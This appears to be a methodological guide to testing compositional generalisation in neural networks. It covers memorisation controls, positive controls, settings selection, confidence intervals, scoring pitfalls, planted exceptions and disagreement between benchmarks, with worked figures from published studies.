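For each of five benchmarks and six models, Zhang and Emami put 50 test items, with their answers, into the training data and held out the other 950. In all 30 combinations, accuracy on the seen items tended to rise with α, while accuracy on the unseen items differed by less than one percentage point between α = 0 and α = 1. As α rose from 0 to 0.6, GPT-2 Small's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, rose from 63.5% to 73.2% on seen items and from 63.2% to 64.8% on unseen items.

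Zhang and Emami did not propose the method for checking tests, but a tester could adapt it in three steps:

1. Choose test items at random and put them into the training data with their answers.
2. Train a model at each of several values of α.
3. Give every model the original items and their paired variants.

If memorising the originals doesn't help with the variants, accuracy on the variants of seen items should stay flat while accuracy on the originals rises. If both rise, memorising does help. The smallest α at which the gap between originals and variants becomes visible shows how sensitive the test is to memorisation.

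Fifty seen items are too few for this purpose. The choice of items alone gives a score of 73% on 50 items a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, which is more than the 8-point gap between seen and unseen items at α = 0.6. The method also calibrates a test only against recall of whole items. To study stitching, the tester would have to add training items that share fragments with the test.

The tester should also check that the dial works as described, because some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Zhang and Emami report that accuracy on seen items rises steadily with α. But GPT-2 Small scored 73.2% on seen ARC-Easy items at α = 0.6 and only 67.4% when they trained it on the sharpened loss alone as a comparison, which is all the formula leaves at α = 1. The paper also gives the model's unseen accuracy at α = 0 as 63.2% in one table and 45.8% in another.

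### Running the positive controls

A program that applies the rule should score 100%. Each item it misses points to a mistake in the answer key, the scorer or the program itself.

The tester must also compare the symbols in the test answers with those in the training answers. Moisio and colleagues point out that COGS's two nesting cases require variable names that never occur in training, which makes them practically impossible for a standard network trained from scratch. A hand-written program would not reveal this problem, because it can write any variable name.

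Giving the test to people can reveal ambiguous questions that a program answers without difficulty. People's scores are also a more realistic ceiling than 100%. For example, people got 80.7% of the answers right in Lake and Baroni's test with an invented language.

The remaining control is to train the same network with more evidence. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues did this in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), using an artificial language of operations on strings. "Echo" repeats the last letter and "reverse" turns the string around, so "reverse echo A B C" gives C C B A. They trained three kinds of network on commands with up to eight operations and tested them on longer ones. An LSTM scored 30%, a convolutional network 31% and a transformer 50%.

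Much of the LSTM's and the convolutional network's trouble with long commands came from the difficulty of the commands rather than a failure to generalise to them. Both networks did about as badly on commands with the same number of operations when training included long commands, although Hupkes and colleagues did find some drop in performance when they grouped the results by length or depth. The transformer did clearly better when training included long commands, so its low score is better evidence of a failure to generalise.

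Extra evidence can also help for a different reason than the tester expects. Adding modifiers such as "painting the spaceship" raised a transformer's score on COGS's modified subjects from 0% to 24.7%, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the change in variable names and word order. Moisio and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 32.0%. They then removed the new modifiers from objects but left them on subjects, where they still supplied the missing positions. Accuracy fell to 0.2%, so the gain had apparently depended on having the same kind of phrase modify both subjects and objects.

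### Choosing a model's settings

Keysers and colleagues advise choosing a network's size, learning rate and length of training on a random split, even if the final test holds out particular combinations. If the tester instead picks the settings that do best on the test distribution, information about that distribution leaks into the model. The score then shows that this type of network can be adjusted to generalise in one known way, but it is weaker evidence of how a finished model would handle an unknown one. Keysers and colleagues chose their own settings on a random split of CFQ and kept them for every other split of CFQ and SCAN.

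Choosing settings by test score also favours lucky runs. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 30%, and scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If the tester runs each setting once and reports the best score, that score will average about 41%. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes this luck, but not the advantage of having chosen the setting to suit the test.

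This bias matters less when a network fails a test than when it passes. Lake and Baroni reported the best of 180 network designs on each SCAN split. Even the best scored only 1.2% on "jump", so reporting the top result strengthens the case that their networks failed.

A random split may give similar scores to settings that perform very differently on new combinations, as Patel and colleagues found with the size of their transformers. Choosing settings with one held-out word and testing with another solves this problem but measures something slightly different, because the tester has selected for broadly that kind of generalisation. Testers should therefore report which method they used.

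### How far apart two scores have to be

Two training runs with the same data and settings can give different scores, because the seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. If n runs have a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval around their average extends on each side by

t × s / √n,

where t depends on the number of runs. For five runs, t is 2.78, so a standard deviation of 6 points gives 2.78 × 6 / √5 ≈ 7.4.

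Suppose this applies to the original COGS averages of 35% for the transformer and 32% for the one-way LSTM. The intervals are then about 28% to 42% and 25% to 39%. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference. Here the difference is 3 points, plus or minus 9, so the scores do not show which model is better.

| Runs of each model | Margin for one average | Margin for the difference between two |
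|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 4.3 points | 5.6 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 32 | 2.2 points | 3.0 points |

With this much variation, a tester would need about 32 runs of each model to distinguish an observed difference of 3 points from chance. The standard deviation can also be much larger. It was 17.6 points for the 32.0% that Moisio and colleagues got on modified subjects, so Wu and colleagues' 24.7% is not evidence of a real disagreement.

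The formula works poorly near 0% and 100%. Keysers and colleagues give an LSTM's accuracy on a random split of SCAN as 99.9%, plus or minus 2.7, an interval that reaches 102.6%. Listing the score of every run is clearer in such cases.

An interval based on seeds covers only variation between seeds. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) retrained the COGS networks with Kim and Linzen's settings. The transformer scored 56.1% and the one-way LSTM 21.3%, which widened the gap between them from 3 points to 35. The transformer's average comes from only three runs with a standard deviation of about 6 points, which gives a margin of 15 points, but even the bottom of that interval is above the transformer's original score of 35%. Something besides the seed must have changed, so a tester who compares a new model with a published score should retrain the older model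 as well.

When the tester prompts a model without training it, the choice of questions usually affects the score more than the seed does. If a model answers half of 149 puzzles correctly, its score has a margin of error of about 8 points from the choice of puzzles alone.

### What averages and exact match hide

Two models can both average 50% on a benchmark with ten cases, one by scoring 50% on every case and the other by scoring 100% on five cases and 0% on the rest. The second model may have learned five relations completely, but the average would not show this. The tester should therefore report the score for each case and the number of cases in which the model is nearly perfect.

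Sometimes accuracy drops sharply within a single relation. Hupkes and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to five letters, and the networks applied each operation almost perfectly at these lengths. At six letters, the LSTM's accuracy dropped to zero. Its average over lengths from one to ten would be about 50%, which would hide the sudden drop that suggests it had learned a separate procedure for each length. The transformer's accuracy declined more gradually and reached zero only beyond nine letters, so it had learned something more general.

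Exact match gives a query with one missing condition the same score as nonsense. On CFQ's first MCD split, Keysers and colleagues found omissions in the answers to 43% to 49% of the test questions, or roughly two thirds of the questions that the networks got wrong. Exact match also makes long answers harder to get right, even if the model is equally reliable at every step. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time, independently, gets a 20-token answer right 82% of the time and a 100-token answer right only 37% of the time.

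Some errors have nothing to do with the relation being tested. Before comparing answers, Sun and colleagues corrected for slight differences in some models' spacing and for a required symbol missing from some models' vocabularies. Moisio and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, ignored the order of terms in a logical form.

Partial credit has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a large difference between models. The database model trained without schemas got 93.5% of names right, close to the 99.1% scored by the model that read the schema. But it got only 72.1% of whole queries right, 22 points below the other model. Reporting both figures takes no extra work and prevents either from misleading the reader.

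A tester can also check whether wrong answers fit a likely cause. To check whether networks failed on long commands because they stopped too early, Hupkes and colleagues counted how many wrong answers were contained in the correct answer. These made up 22% of the LSTM's errors, 6% of the convolutional network's and 8% of the transformer's, so early stopping was not the main cause.

### Planted exceptions

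A child who says "goed" instead of "went" has probably not heard anyone say it, so the mistake suggests that the child knows how to form regular past tenses. Hupkes and colleagues used the same idea to test networks by adding exceptions to their string language.

Hupkes and colleagues chose four pairs of operations and changed the answer whenever both operations in a pair occurred together. For example, "reverse echo A B C" should give C C B A, but the training data gave A B C C. These exceptions made up only 0.1% of the uses of the less common operation in each pair. During training, they counted how often the network gave the regular answer to these commands, although the training data always gave the exceptional one.

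| Network | Highest share of exceptions answered by the rule |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 68% |
| Convolutional network | 79% |
| Transformer | 88% |

A lookup table could not produce these errors, because the regular answers to these commands are not in the training data. The networks must have worked them out from other uses of the operations. A network that stitches together small memorised fragments could also produce them, so the result rules out recall of whole items but not every kind of memorisation. Each figure is the highest value reached during training, which makes the networks look more consistent than an average over training would.

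How networks treat exceptions depends heavily on how common the exceptions are. At a frequency of 0.5%, the networks hardly ever applied the rule to them. At 0.01%, the LSTM and the transformer still applied it even at the end of training. At frequencies in between, the transformer and the convolutional network first applied the rule and then learned the exceptions, as a good learner should. The LSTM stopped giving the regular answer but often failed to learn the exceptional one, so its early errors looked more rule-like than its final behaviour. A tester should therefore plant exceptions at several frequencies and track the answers throughout training.

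### Consistency and internal checks

Another test that does not depend on correct answers is to replace a word with a synonym and check whether the answer stays the same. Hupkes and colleagues invented synonyms for four operations. When each synonym was as common as the original, the transformer gave matching answers 98% of the time and the LSTM 80%. When the synonyms appeared in training only in commands with a single operation, the figures fell to 90% and 60%.

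A model's two answers can match just because both are correct, even if the model doesn't treat the words as synonyms. Hupkes and colleagues therefore also looked at pairs in which at least one answer was wrong. In the harder condition, the answers matched in only 34% of these pairs for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM, so even the transformer had probably learned the two words largely separately.

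Hupkes and colleagues also compared each network's answer to a whole command with the answer it reached one operation at a time, using its own intermediate results. The two answers matched for 46% to 59% of commands. The networks may have combined several operations into one step, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the intermediate strings were often longer than the five letters allowed in training. Most of the errors the researchers examined came from these longer strings.

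Habibi and colleagues looked for evidence inside the database models. They made 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema and applied three checks to each pair:

- changing the word has to change the model's preference between two possible names by a minimum amount;
- copying the model's internal state for the original word into the changed prompt, at a single layer, has to restore at least 90% of the original preference;
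- the layer that works most often across the pairs has to work for this pair too.

The model trained with schemas passed all three checks on 76% of the pairs, compared with 59% for the model trained without them. This 17-point gap is larger than the gap in correct names, so Habibi and colleagues argue that the checks separate the models better than accuracy does. But the gap in correct whole queries is larger still, at 22 points, and measuring it doesn't require access to the models' internal states.

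The 59% pass rate is a bigger problem. That model had never seen a schema during fine-tuning, so it should have failed the checks. It may favour words that appear in the prompt, a tendency it could have learned from ordinary text. The checks separated the models better when the changed word was a synonym that also served as a column name, with pass rates of 55% and 25%, but each type of change had only 20 pairs. Internal checks need positive controls and comparison with rival explanations as much as ordinary tests do.

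### Benchmarks that rank models differently

If several benchmarks measure the same ability, they should put models in roughly the same order. Sun and colleagues checked this with six models and 18 splits of four datasets: SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, a collection of database questions written by people. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models:

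τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Six models make 15 pairs, so one pair changing places moves τ by 0.13.

The average agreement between different splits was 0.22, so two splits put only about nine of the 15 pairs in the same order on average. Repeating the same split with new seeds gave 0.76, or about 13 of the 15. Random variation therefore explains only part of the disagreement. Ten of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, which Sun and colleagues counted as high.

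Some of the disagreements between benchmarks are large. BART scored 78.6% on COGS's generalisation set but 0.4% on SCAN's "jump" split, where T5 scored 95.0%. A reader who knew only BART's COGS score might expect the model to handle commands such as "jump twice".

Splitting different datasets by the same method did not make their results agree much. Agreement averaged 0.32, slightly below the 0.38 average for splits of one dataset by different methods. For length splits of the four datasets, it was only 0.16. Agreement was higher between splits of the two datasets written by people, at 0.54, but many of the highest values were between a compositional split and an ordinary random one. The shared ranking may therefore reflect general skill with such questions rather than skill with new combinations.

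When Sun and colleagues replaced words in three of the datasets with invented strings, pretrained models did much worse, but models trained from scratch did not. Agreement between each original split and its changed version ranged from 0.23 to 0.69, although the relation was the same.

These results are strong evidence against treating a score on any one benchmark as a measure of general compositional ability, but weaker evidence about whether such an ability exists. The benchmarks may measure several distinct abilities, or one ability mixed with skill at handling long answers, unfamiliar notation and particular words. Six models are too few to tell which.

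Low agreement between tests also does not make any one of them invalid. A test of whether a model can use a noun in a new grammatical role can still be valid if it ranks models differently from a test of longer commands, as long as the tester describes the result as a finding about nouns in new roles.

The table gives the conclusion that each pattern of scores permits, assuming that the tester has run the rivals and controls.

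| Pattern of scores | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The model scores high and every rival scores low | None of the listed rivals explains the score, which is evidence for the relation on this kind of new item |
| The model and a rival both score high | The test does not show whether the model learned the relation |
| The model scores low but passes when training includes more evidence | It can produce the answers but did not learn the relation from the original training set |
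| The model scores low even with much more evidence | The cause may be the network, its training or the format, so the score says little about generalisation |
| The rule program or most people fail | The test needs repair before anyone interprets a model's score |
| Some cases score near 100% and others near 0% | The model handles some kinds of new item and not others, and the average describes neither |
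| Partial credit is high but exact match is low | The model gets many parts right, and its errors need inspection |
| Most wrong answers are the ones a rival predicts | The model probably used that rival on those items |
| The model applies the rule to planted exceptions | It does not rely only on recall of whole items, but it may still stitch fragments |
| The interval for the difference between two models includes zero | The test does not rank them |
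| The model scores high on one benchmark and low on another | Any claim has to name the relation and the kind of new item, not a general ability |
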